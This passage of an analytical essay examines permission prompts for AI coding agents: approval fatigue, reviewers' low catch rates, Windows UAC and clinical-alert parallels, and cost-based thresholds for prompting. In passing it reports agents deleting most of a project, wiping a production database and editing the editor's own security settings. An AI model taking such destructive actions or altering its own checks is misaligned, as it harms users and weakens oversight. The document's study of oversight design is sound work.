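It also assumes that the user can't easily turn off prompts for just the mislabeled tool. If the prompt for `search_tickets` has a button that allows only that tool, a sensible user clicks it and keeps the other checks. But before an overnight run, the user has to foresee every prompt, and the only sure way to avoid a stall is a single setting that turns them all off.

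### Whether needless prompts are the reason people switch checks off

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that frequent prompts cause users to turn them off. Users who turn off prompts do receive a lot of them, but that doesn't show that these users would have left prompts on if they had received fewer.

The best evidence for the claim comes from individual cases. In one of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues analyzed, a Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. In other reports, a sandbox blocked legitimate work and the host kept offering to rerun the failed command outside it, until users disabled the sandbox altogether. Zhong and colleagues conclude that people who auto-approve everything accept the risk because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session.

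The count of 80 reports involving automatic approval does not measure how dangerous automatic approval is, though. Those 80 are 28% of the reports, and Anthropic found that 25% of its sessions started in bypass mode. The populations differ too much to compare properly, but if a quarter of all agent use ran without prompts, about a quarter of the incidents would too, even if prompts made no difference. Only 158 of the 290 reports describe confirmed harm. The rest describe demonstrated attacks or flaws that hadn't yet hurt anyone.

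Trębacz and colleagues also blame frustration for the switch to full access. That is believable, but all of these sources had a reason to judge prompts harshly. OpenAI and Anthropic were each introducing an automated replacement for prompts when they made this case, and Zhong and colleagues were proposing a file system that needs fewer of them.

Anthropic's earlier study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (reposted by The Greek Courier, 2026), instead attributes the rise in automatic approval to "a steady accumulation of trust". It adds that Claude Code asked about each action by default, so some users may have been adjusting the product to their preferences. If trust is the cause, a user who has watched the agent do good work for months would loosen the controls even if every label were right.

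In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how much autonomy they gave their coding agents. The answers varied much more between developers than between activities. This hints that prompts are not the main reason people loosen control, since they might then do so mostly in the activities that produce the most prompts, but the survey did not count prompts. More than half of the responses about what would persuade developers to grant more autonomy called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

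A developer who runs an agent in a disposable container, with no credentials and a copy of the code, can lose very little from any one call. Switching off prompts with bypass mode can be reasonable in this case because it saves time. A statistic that counts the session as a disabled check makes the situation look worse than it is.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. They found that permission decisions depended on the risk of the action, its fit with the task, familiarity with the agent, and the environment it ran in. Time pressure and trust affected how closely people looked. They warn toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue.

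Some people also turn checks back on when the stakes rise. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he had wanted the hands-off pace of bypass mode without the risk, and he now uses auto mode for most work. When a session touches production infrastructure, he checks each call by hand again. The phrase "under-labeling all tools" overstates what a user like him does. But he has to notice in time that a session has reached production, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database acted as if it were in staging.

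An experiment could settle the question by randomly giving some users more needless prompts than others and counting how many in each group switch the checks off. Without one, it seems fair to say that needless prompts lead some users to grant broad permissions, and that nobody knows how many of the 25% of sessions in bypass mode result from them. The 20 percentage points in the example above could easily be five or 40.

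### User Account Control in Windows Vista and Windows 7

Microsoft faced this problem on hundreds of millions of computers and published some of its data. User Account Control (UAC), introduced with Windows Vista, asked the user to confirm any change that affected the whole system, such as installing software or turning off the firewall. Fathi, the Microsoft vice president responsible for the core of Windows, reported in a 2008 post, *User Account Control*, that people saw at least one prompt in 50% of their sessions in the first months after release. A session ran from logon to logoff, or for at most a day. He also reported that 775,312 different programs had produced prompts.

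Much of this was over-labeling. Most people used an account with full administrator rights, so for years developers had written programs that demanded those rights without needing them. Vista treated the demand as a sign of danger. Windows itself caused about 40% of all prompts. Internet Explorer also showed its own warning before a downloaded program ran, and UAC often followed it with a second one.

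Public complaints about the User Account Control (UAC) prompts in Windows Vista resembled the argument about agents, but most people kept the prompts on. Microsoft's *What Percentage of Consumers Have UAC Enabled on Windows Vista?* (2008) reports that UAC was on in 88% of consumer sessions, up from 84%. A Microsoft employee had examined data from nine million sessions in late 2007, excluding the company's own computers. He was checking a claim by the editor of *Maximum PC* magazine that UAC was so annoying that most users turned it off within moments.

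This is the best evidence against the idea that annoying prompts inevitably lead people to switch checks off, but it may not apply to coding agents, for two reasons. First, coding agents can prompt people far more often. DeVaan reports in *Update on UAC* that people found the prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session, and an agent that asks 200 times a day far exceeds that. Second, a coding agent's prompts may be easier to turn off. Fathi admits that Vista's off switch was hard to find, whereas a coding agent's prompt may include a button that permanently stops similar prompts.

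If users can't easily turn off the needless prompts that over-labeling causes, they may stop paying attention to them instead. Vista's users approved 89% of prompts, and 91% after the first major update. In one lab study, only 13% of participants could say specifically why they were seeing a prompt. Fathi worried that people were answering out of habit.

The prompts also put pressure on developers to rewrite their software so that it no longer required administrator rights. Largely as a result, the number of programs and tasks that triggered prompts had fallen from 775,312 to 168,149 by August 2008. The share of sessions with a prompt fell from 50% to 33%, partly because people install less software as a computer ages. Something similar could happen with MCP servers, where a developer whose harmless tools keep triggering prompts can set the missing read-only hint. But users keep getting the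 prompts until the developer does this, and the developer may never hear about the problem.

For Windows 7, Microsoft tried to remove needless prompts while keeping the permission check. In Vista, users could only turn all the prompts on or all of them off. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* describes four levels for Windows 7, with a new default that asked when a program tried to change the system but not when users changed Windows settings themselves. Based on early testing, Microsoft expected users to see prompts 29% less often (Computerworld, *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims*). Microsoft also rewrote the dialog, and 83% of participants who tested the new designs could say why they were seeing it.

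Before settling on the default, Microsoft compared two groups of people using a test version. One group had the new setting and the other had "Always Notify", which behaves like Vista. DeVaan reports that the Always Notify group went over the limit of two prompts in one session out of 6.7, compared with one in 24 for the group with the new setting. Microsoft found no meaningful difference in how often malware reached the two groups' computers. The extra prompts therefore caused a good deal of irritation without adding any protection that Microsoft could detect, although DeVaan doesn't give the size of the groups, and a small test could miss a modest benefit. He also doesn't say how many people in each group turned UAC off, a comparison that would have come close to the missing experiment.

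Later data on infected computers don't fill the gap. Computerworld's *Users turning off UAC put their PCs at risk, says Microsoft* reports that on one day, nearly 23% of the machines on which Microsoft found certain dangerous malware had User Account Control (UAC) disabled. Some owners had presumably switched it off to avoid the prompts. But several families of malware also switched it off themselves, so the figure combines machines infected after UAC was disabled with machines where the infection disabled it.

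Microsoft refused one popular request, to let users mark parts of Windows as always allowed. *Reducing elevation prompts in RC1* explains why, using the example of the Management Console, a program that opens many administrative tools. If a user permanently allowed it to change device settings, malware could start it with other parameters and do something else. A rule that allows every command beginning with "python" has the same flaw.

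The new default also had a security flaw. Windows 7 no longer asked about changes to Windows settings, including the UAC level, so a program could imitate the user's keystrokes and turn UAC off without triggering a prompt. DeVaan at first defended the design, arguing that malware would already have to be running on the computer. Readers replied that they wanted a prompt for that one change and would accept the rest. Microsoft soon gave in, and its *Windows 7 Latest News on UAC Changes* announced that changing the level would require confirmation. Coding agents can create the same flaw when they have free access to a project's files. In three of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, agents used that access to change the editor's own security settings.

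## How repeated prompts weaken the person who approves

Even users who leave the prompts on are protected only while they pay attention to them. The formula for the cost of a miss used a fixed catch rate, such as 75%, but a human reviewer's catch rate can fall over an afternoon. Besides wasting the user's time, 200 needless prompts about `search_tickets` may therefore make the user less likely to catch a harmful call to `delete_records`.

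### Why people click "allow" so quickly

A developer who approves a long shell command one second after the prompt appears has not had time to read it. The quick approval could have several causes, which call for different remedies.

"Approval fatigue" usually refers to any decline in a reviewer's attention as prompts accumulate, which covers both habituation and fatigue in the narrow sense. Habituation means that a repeated signal draws less attention, even from someone who is well rested. One of the 18 practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after the agent kept asking for similar ones. Fatigue in the narrow sense means that the reviewer tires from the effort of judging. Another interviewee still read each request and called the work exhausting. A break should help a tired reviewer, while a habituated one might respond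 better to a prompt that looks different from the others.

Rubber-stamping means approving a tool call without judging it, whatever the cause, and it can happen on the first prompt of the day. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to deliver something.

Reasonable trust can look the same as careless approval to an observer. Three interviewees said they paid less attention to prompts in a controlled environment, where a mistaken approval can do little harm. Wu and colleagues accept that it can be sensible to approve familiar or low-risk actions without close review. The habit becomes a problem when the developer keeps it after moving to production.

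A reviewer can also read a prompt properly and still approve the wrong thing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Grigorev's approval of `terraform destroy` may be an example, and fewer prompts would probably not have prevented it. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that people making quick, routine decisions don't easily switch to slow analysis mid-task. If so, a long run of routine approvals leaves a reviewer poorly prepared to examine a dangerous request. Their position paper draws on older automation research and offers a plausible mechanism, but it includes no measurements of permission prompts.

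### One dangerous command among routine ones

To measure a reviewer's catch rate, a researcher has to know which calls the reviewer should refuse, so Anthropic planted one in each session of a coding study. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a specially built test environment. The testers knew somebody was evaluating them, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

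The testers caught the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier did far better on the same commands.

In the `delete_records` example, a prompt saved $3 per call when the reviewer caught 75% of unwanted calls. It would save 68 cents if the reviewer caught 17%, and 20 cents at 5%.

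The low starting point may be a bigger problem than the decline. Even early on, before many prompts had piled up, testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands, and the late rate was less than a third of that. Eliminating needless prompts might keep a reviewer near the early rate, but that rate is still poor.

The decline from 17% to 5% may also overstate how much any one person changes. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts in the same time, so the late group may have included more people who were careless from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers had passed 50 prompts, or whether it chose the moment of the swap at random.

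The overall figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so chance matters little. The artificial setting is a more serious concern, because the testers had no stake in the code and their mistakes would not hurt any customers. Testers who wanted to finish a paid session had a reason to keep clicking, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm.

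Older laboratory experiments, reviewed in Akhawe and Felt's 2013 study of browser warnings, *Alice in Warningland*, suggest that such effects can be large. In one experiment, 46% of participants said they had clicked through a warning because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to complete the task. In another, 57 people saw a warning while logging in to a bank's website, and 53% clicked through. Among those using their own passwords, 36% did.

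On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. On balance, the testers probably did worse than developers would when protecting their own production database. But 13.6% is so low that the catch rate in ordinary use could be much higher and still be poor.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published in its August announcement of auto mode as the default. It was more reserved in its earlier post on the classifier, where it called switching to the classifier "arguably a regression" for someone who manually approves every action with care. The August announcement still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production themselves. Both remarks fit a narrow reading of the experiment, as a measurement of how people usually click through prompts rather than how well they could review them. An independent group could repeat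 the experiment with developers working in their own repositories, since changing only the text of a prompt puts nothing at risk.

### What a 97% approval rate can and can't show

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in March 2026. Anthropic took the high rate as a sign that many users were clicking reflexively. That may well be true, but confirming it would require an estimate of how many calls users should have refused.

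Suppose `delete_records` is correctly labeled "destructive" and does what the user wants in 999 of 1,000 calls. A perfect reviewer rejects the one bad call, while a reviewer who approves everything lets it through. Their approval rates are 99.9% and 100%, so the approval rate is a poor measure of how well someone catches bad calls.

Two reviewers can even have the same approval rate and opposite catch rates. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 prompts concern harmful calls:

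| Reviewer | Harmful calls refused | Harmless calls refused | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every prompt, somewhat cautious | 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97% | 100% |
| Refuses 3% of prompts at random | 0.3 of 10, on average | 29.7 of 990, on average | 97% | 3% |

Inside OpenAI, the automated reviewer of Codex actions approved 99% of those it checked. An approval rate of 97% is, if anything, slightly low by comparison, though the users and tools were different.

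The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Refusals fell by more than half, which could mean that users were paying less attention or that better models were proposing fewer bad actions. More users were also writing rules that let routine commands run without a prompt, which should have lowered the approval rate by leaving a riskier mix of prompts. Something outweighed that effect, but the published figures can't show whether it was worse reviewing or better agents.

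Hospitals have the same problem with drug alerts. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions, but pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of them. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified any action before the patient's next regular visit. Some of these doctors may have dismissed alerts without reading them and been right by luck, because nearly all the alerts were safe to dismiss.

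Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code asks them to approve, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This difference is harder to explain by agents behaving well alone. A plan explains what the agent intends to do before the work begins, and it is easier to form an opinion about a plan than about a line of shell code.

Some of the gap between 39% and 3% probably reflects how often plans and commands are actually wrong, so it doesn't measure inattention alone. Developers seem to object more to an agent's direction than to its commands. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or headed the wrong way, and 54% because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Users may also reject a plan simply to revise a draft, without thinking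 it dangerous.

### Correct labels cause fatigue too

Correcting the label on `search_tickets` removes its prompts, but the prompts on `delete_records` remain. At 500 calls a month, the reviewer sees an unwanted deletion about once every two months, after roughly a thousand prompts for deletions that were fine. Although the label on `delete_records` is correct, the reviewer's experience is much the same as with a wrong label, because the answer is almost always yes.

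Over-labeling makes unwanted actions a smaller share of the prompts a reviewer sees. If `search_tickets` adds its 4,200 prompts a month, about one prompt in 9,400 is for an unwanted deletion, instead of one in 1,000. A reviewer who learns from experience will come to expect that a prompt almost never matters.

Labels may also affect how closely people read prompts. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 of their 115 survey respondents about permissions. Of these, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only permissions than other kinds. This is a sensible way to divide attention if the labels are right. When a prompt wrongly describes `search_tickets` as destructive, the reviewer gives it attention that could have gone to other requests.

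A false "read-only" label could do harm even in a host that prompts before every call. A reviewer who saw a request to run `delete_records` labeled read-only would have a reason to check it less carefully. Nobody seems to have tested how much this lowers the share of harmful calls that reviewers catch. The name `delete_records` might still put reviewers on guard, but a name like `sync_workspace` probably would not.

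### What developers say about their own habits

A developer can inspect the code an agent writes, run it and come back to it later. To answer a permission prompt, the developer has to predict the effect of an action that hasn't happened yet, usually in the middle of other work. Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers suggests that those who review code carefully are not much more careful than others about permission prompts.

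Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents generated, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share among the other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The survey asked about seven types of action, so a developer who often approved web access without close review but closely reviewed every deletion would count toward the 61%. For individual types, the share who often approved without close review ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, external APIs or connected tools.

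Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Those who had heard of a security or privacy incident, or of some other worrying practice involving agents, were more likely to approve actions without close review (70% compared with 43%). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might increase both the number of incidents they hear about and the number of actions they approve. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported scrutinizing six of the seven types of action less than other developers did.

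Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of what changed in the code, were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive or privileged commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives developers something concrete to check. It may also be that thorough people both inspect diffs and review actions closely.

These answers show that approval without close review is common, but they don't show that repeated prompts cause it. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that scrutiny falls as requests accumulate, but they leave testing this to later studies.

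The survey by Salerno and colleagues comes closer because it covered change over time. A third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful about permission requests, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. Nearly half (47.7%) believed that they read requests carefully. That is hard to reconcile with the other study's catch rate of 13.6%, although the two studies involved different people, and someone can read a command carefully without seeing what is wrong with it. People probably overstate how careful they are, and Salerno and colleagues think that 33.6% is an underestimate.

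### Yan's comparison of three permission designs

If people tire of prompts, asking them less often should improve their answers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of asking. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of emails, calendar tasks and a trip to the airport. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

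One group approved or refused every action. For another group, a model let eight actions through and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The remaining participants set four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approval of every action | Review by a model | User-written rules |
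|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The user-written rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action. They blocked about 14 points less than review by a model, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

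The rules failed mostly because participants didn't decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the prompts they saw. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The approval rate was high partly because anyone who had chosen "never" for a category got no prompts about it. But that can't explain why a lower share of overreach was blocked, since that share includes the actions that "never" rules stopped.

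The comparison between the other two groups is more relevant to needless prompts. With the model's help, seven in ten prompts concerned overreach, compared with only seven in 18 without it. Participants with the model's help approved a slightly larger share of the overreach, although fewer and better-targeted prompts should have made them more alert. The difference is small enough to be chance, and 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anybody, so there may have been little lost attention to restore. Still, the experiment does not support the hope that people automatically spend the time they save thinking harder about the remaining prompts.

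Not every approval in this experiment was a mistake. Yan counted $12 travel insurance as overreach because the task didn't call for it, but a participant might have been glad to have it. It helps to compare the approvals with what participants had said before the simulated day about how an assistant should treat particular actions. In 56 cases, a participant with rules had answered "never" for an action and later received a prompt about it, and in 24 of those cases the participant approved. Seeing the request in context may have changed some minds for good reasons, but it also seems likely that people find it easier to approve a request in front of them than they expected.

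No real money or messages were at stake, and Yan added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment. The gap was similar, at 25 percentage points, among the participants from before that addition. People in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so a user's confidence in a permission system is a poor guide to how much protection it gives.

Yan's participants who judged every action stopped 59.6% of overreach, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Yan's participants did little besides answer prompts, and each prompt described the action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved. Anthropic's testers were also coding and may have seen dozens of prompts before the dangerous one. The actions differed too, so the gap can't be attributed to any one cause, but it does show that no single catch rate applies to human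 reviewers in general.

### Warnings that people heed

Before 2013, many security experts believed that warnings were useless because people clicked through all of them. Akhawe and Felt checked this against more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed users in May and June of that year.

| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
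| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL (the browser can't verify the site's identity) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded the malware and phishing warnings. These filled the whole page, appeared only when a site was on Google's list of dangerous sites, and were almost always right. SSL warnings were far less reliable, because a harmless site with a badly configured certificate triggers the same warning as an attack.

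How often a warning appeared also seemed to matter. The most common SSL error in Chrome, an untrusted issuer, accounted for 56% of SSL warnings, and people clicked through 81.8% of them, about half within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates accounted for 17.6%, and people clicked through 57.4% of those and took longer to do it. Akhawe and Felt consider this consistent with warning fatigue. They also suggest that an expired certificate may surprise people because the site worked before, so frequency may not be the whole explanation.

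Part of the difference between the browsers' click-through rates could come from how often they repeated warnings. By default, Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit. Suppose a user turns back at one site's warning and visits another site nine times, clicking through any warning there. Chrome would record nine click-throughs in ten warnings, and Firefox one in two, for the same behavior. Approval rates for agents have the same flaw. A host that remembers approvals will report a lower rate than one that asks every time, even if its users judge no better.

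Making the "allow" button harder to reach seems to do little. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet people bypassed Chrome's more often. Akhawe and Felt think users may decide once, when the warning appears, and then click as many times as necessary.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analyzed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, including more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and screening tests. A clinician's likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit, and by another 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient.

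The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders also didn't decline over the following months, as it should have if people got used to them. These results point to overload and repetition more than to habituation. But six reminders are not many. Patients with more illnesses also trigger more reminders and leave the doctor less time for each, which could explain some of the effect. If the finding carries over to agents, ten prompts in one task would do more damage than the same ten spread over a week, and repeated prompts about the same harmless tool would be especially harmful.

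The timing of a prompt can also matter. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a participant described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and dismissing a request to update the patient's resuscitation status because it wasn't a priority at that moment. Permission prompts also often arrive while the user is thinking about something else. The interviews suggest that asking people about their fatigue can be a misleading way to measure it. A participant reported no fatigue from the record system's alerts, because they were so ineffective that the staff didn't rely on them.

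Sorting alerts by severity may keep people from dismissing the important ones. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* describes a comparison by Paterno and colleagues of two hospitals that checked prescriptions for drug interactions. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital whose system separated alerts by severity, and 34% at the hospital whose system didn't. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, and the 100% rate may mean that clinicians couldn't override those alerts. A "destructive" label serves the same purpose as a severity tier, and it works only if harmless tools don't carry it.

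## Where to set the threshold when each error has a fixed cost

A labeler that gives a tool a 30% chance of being destructive still has to call it safe or dangerous. The better choice is the label with the lower expected cost. This is easiest to work out if the costs are fixed, so that the thousandth prompt of the day costs as much and protects as well as the first. The calculation needs five quantities:

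| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | The inferred probability that the tool is destructive |
| u | The share of a destructive tool's calls that would do unwanted harm |
| H | The average loss when such a call runs |
| d | The catch rate of the prompt |
| c | The cost of one prompt, mainly the user's time |

If the host labels the tool safe, every call runs, and the expected cost per call is p × u × H. If the host labels it dangerous, the user pays c on every call, and the harm that the prompt fails to catch still happens. The expected cost per call is then c + p × u × (1 − d) × H. The "dangerous" label is cheaper when the harm it prevents, p × d × u × H, exceeds c. Dividing both sides by d × u × H gives the threshold:

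threshold = c / (d × u × H)

The denominator is the amount a prompt saves per call on a tool that is certainly destructive. In the earlier examples, a prompt on `delete_records` saved $3 per call, and a needless prompt on `search_tickets` cost 28 cents. With those figures, a host should prompt for any tool with a probability of being destructive above about 0.09.

The number of calls doesn't appear in the formula. A tool that runs 5,000 times a month can do a hundred times as much harm as one that runs 50 times, but it also causes a hundred times as many prompts, so the two effects cancel.

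The formula assumes that reviewers never refuse a call they should have allowed. If they do, c should include the cost of those refusals. For example, if a reviewer wrongly refuses 2% of good calls and each refusal causes $5 of extra work, prompting for a good call costs an average of 10 cents on top of the reviewer's time.

### Strong gates, weak gates and large losses

Suppose a prompt costs $0.50, which is 30 seconds of somebody's time at $60 an hour. Suppose also that one in 1,000 calls to a destructive tool is unwanted, and that an unwanted call costs $5,000 on average. Without a prompt, the average loss is then $5 per call to a destructive tool.

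The table uses catch rates of 90%, 13.6% and about 5%. The first is close to the 89% that Anthropic reports for its classifier. The other two are the rates for Anthropic's paid testers, overall and late in long sessions.

| Catch rate | Saved per call if the tool is destructive (H = $5,000) | Threshold if H = $5,000 | Threshold if H = $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $4.50 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| 13.6% | $0.68 | 0.74 | 0.007 |
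| 5% | $0.25 | None | 0.02 |

A severe possible loss lowers the threshold, and a reviewer who misses many unwanted calls raises it. If the reviewer catches 90% of unwanted calls, the host should prompt for a tool that has a one-in-nine chance of being destructive. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, the host should label a tool safe even when it is more likely than not to be destructive. But if the average loss is $500,000, the threshold with that same reviewer falls below a 1% chance that the tool is destructive.

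At a catch rate of 5% and an average loss of $5,000, the formula gives a threshold of 2. Since a probability can't exceed 1, prompting a person is never worth the cost. Even if the host were certain that the tool deletes customer records, it would spend 50 cents to save 25 cents.

The tool still loses $5 per call on average, so the host needs a better gate. If the tool is worth less than $5 per call to the user, the host could remove it instead.

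### The same rule in cost-sensitive classification

The formula is a special case of a standard machine learning rule. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out how to choose between two labels when the errors have different costs. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), Pauker and Kassirer had independently introduced the same kind of reasoning into medicine.

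The method starts with a table of what each label costs in each case. With a catch rate of 90%, the costs per call in the example are:

| | Tool is harmless | Tool is destructive |
|---|---|---|
| **Label: safe** | $0 | $5.00 |
| **Label: dangerous** | $0.50 | $1.00 |

The $1.00 is the 50-cent prompt plus 50 cents of harm that the reviewer misses. Using the wrong label costs an extra $0.50 if the tool is harmless and an extra $4.00 if it is destructive. Elkan's threshold is the first amount divided by the sum of the two, or 0.50 / 4.50 = 0.11, as before. Elkan also points out that multiplying every entry in the table by the same number doesn't change the best decision, which is why call frequency cancels out.

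Many papers use a shorter version of the rule. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the threshold as the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies this version to security alerts. It assumes that a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 0.09.

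In the tool example, the harm from a miss ($5) is also ten times the cost of a prompt ($0.50), so a host that used the shorter formula would set its threshold at 0.09 regardless of the catch rate. That is nearly right for a reviewer who catches 90% of unwanted calls, but far too low for one who catches 13.6%. The shorter formula works only if correct labels cost nothing, but a correct "dangerous" label still results in a $0.50 prompt, and the reviewer still approves some unwanted calls.

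Elkan warns about a similar mistake in a well-known set of German credit data. Its cost table assigns a cost to refusing a good customer but none to refusing a bad one, although the bank lends nothing and has the same cash flow either way. A host makes this mistake if it counts the time spent on needless prompts but not the time spent on necessary ones.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a rule that a language model should hand a task to a person when the model's probability of being right is below 1 − (labor cost / error cost). Applied to tools, this is the threshold formula with a catch rate of 100%, because the rule includes the cost of the person's time and assumes the person makes no mistakes.

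Elkan's rule also requires the wrong label to cost more than the right one. This condition fails when the reviewer has a 5% catch rate, because labeling a destructive tool "safe" then costs $5.00 per call, while labeling it "dangerous" costs $5.25. Elkan shows that the best policy is then to give every example the same label, which here is "safe".

Costs can also differ between cases. In Elkan's illustration, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card transaction and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. Approving a legitimate transaction earns the bank 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 transaction if the chance of fraud is above 15%, and a $10,000 transaction if it is above about 2%. The bank can be right to refuse a large transaction even when it is probably legitimate.

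A host shouldn't use a single threshold for all tools either. If the worst a suspicious tool could do is delete $10 of scratch files, no 50-cent prompt would be worthwhile in the example. A tool that might move money should have a much lower threshold, even if the evidence that it does is weaker.

### Why the average loss matters more than the typical one

Suppose an unwanted call usually costs $500 but costs $500,000 one time in a hundred. The average cost is 0.99 × $500 + 0.01 × $500,000, or about $5,500, and the rare $500,000 loss accounts for 91% of it.

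With a 90% catch rate, the average loss gives a threshold of 0.10. A host that used the typical loss of $500 would get a threshold of 1.1 and so never prompt anyone. Its estimate of the loss would be right 99 times out of 100, but it would still choose the more expensive policy for any tool that was probably destructive.

The average loss from an unwanted call is hard to estimate from experience, because a record of 50 such calls has a 61% chance of containing no disaster. The recorded average would then be $500, less than a tenth of the true figure. If the record included one disaster, the average would be about $10,500, nearly double the true figure. At 500 calls a month, with one in 1,000 unwanted, it would take more than eight years to collect 50 cases. A host therefore has to estimate the worst losses from what the tool can reach, such as the size of the database or the balance of the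 account, as well as from past incidents.

An average also counts one loss of $500,000 the same as a thousand losses of $500. A large company might accept this, but the single large loss might bankrupt a small one. For the small company, H should be higher than the average financial loss, which lowers the threshold further.

### When a score is not a true probability

The formula needs p to be calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the tools that get a score of 0.3 are destructive. Without calibration, a score of 0.11 doesn't necessarily mean an 11% chance that the tool is destructive. According to *Classifier Calibration* (2021), calibrated probabilities let a user adjust the threshold directly when costs or base rates change.

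A calibration error matters only when it moves a tool across the threshold. Suppose 20% of the tools a labeler scores at 0.05 are actually destructive. With a 90% catch rate, the threshold is 0.11, so the host labels all of these tools safe. That costs $1.00 per call on average, compared with $0.60 if the host had prompted. With a 13.6% catch rate, the same error costs nothing, because 0.05 and 0.20 are both below the threshold of 0.74.

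Language models are often overconfident. *Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in these models, cites evidence that reinforcement learning can make their calibration worse. Calibration also depends on where the score comes from. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that a model's token probabilities (the probabilities it assigns to possible next pieces of text) can be well calibrated while the confidence it states in words is not, or the reverse. A host therefore has to test the score it uses.

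Models also tend to state their confidence at only a few distinct levels. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) tested 25 combinations of models and question sets. The scores ranked cases surprisingly well, but each combination produced only 1 to 13 levels. If a model never gives a tool a probability below 0.05, a threshold of 0.007 has the same effect as prompting for everything. Recalibrating the scores can't help, because it changes the value of each level without adding more levels. Asking ten questions about each case and combining the answers produced up to 282 levels, but needed ten times as many model calls and sometimes made strong models rank cases less accurately. The nine models tested were small or are now old, so current ones may use a finer scale.

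Sun and colleagues also point out that these scores are easy to misread. A model that answers "not destructive" with 95% confidence assigns a 5% probability to the tool being destructive, not 95%. They suggest that earlier studies made language models look less reliable than they are by confusing confidence in an answer with the probability of a class.

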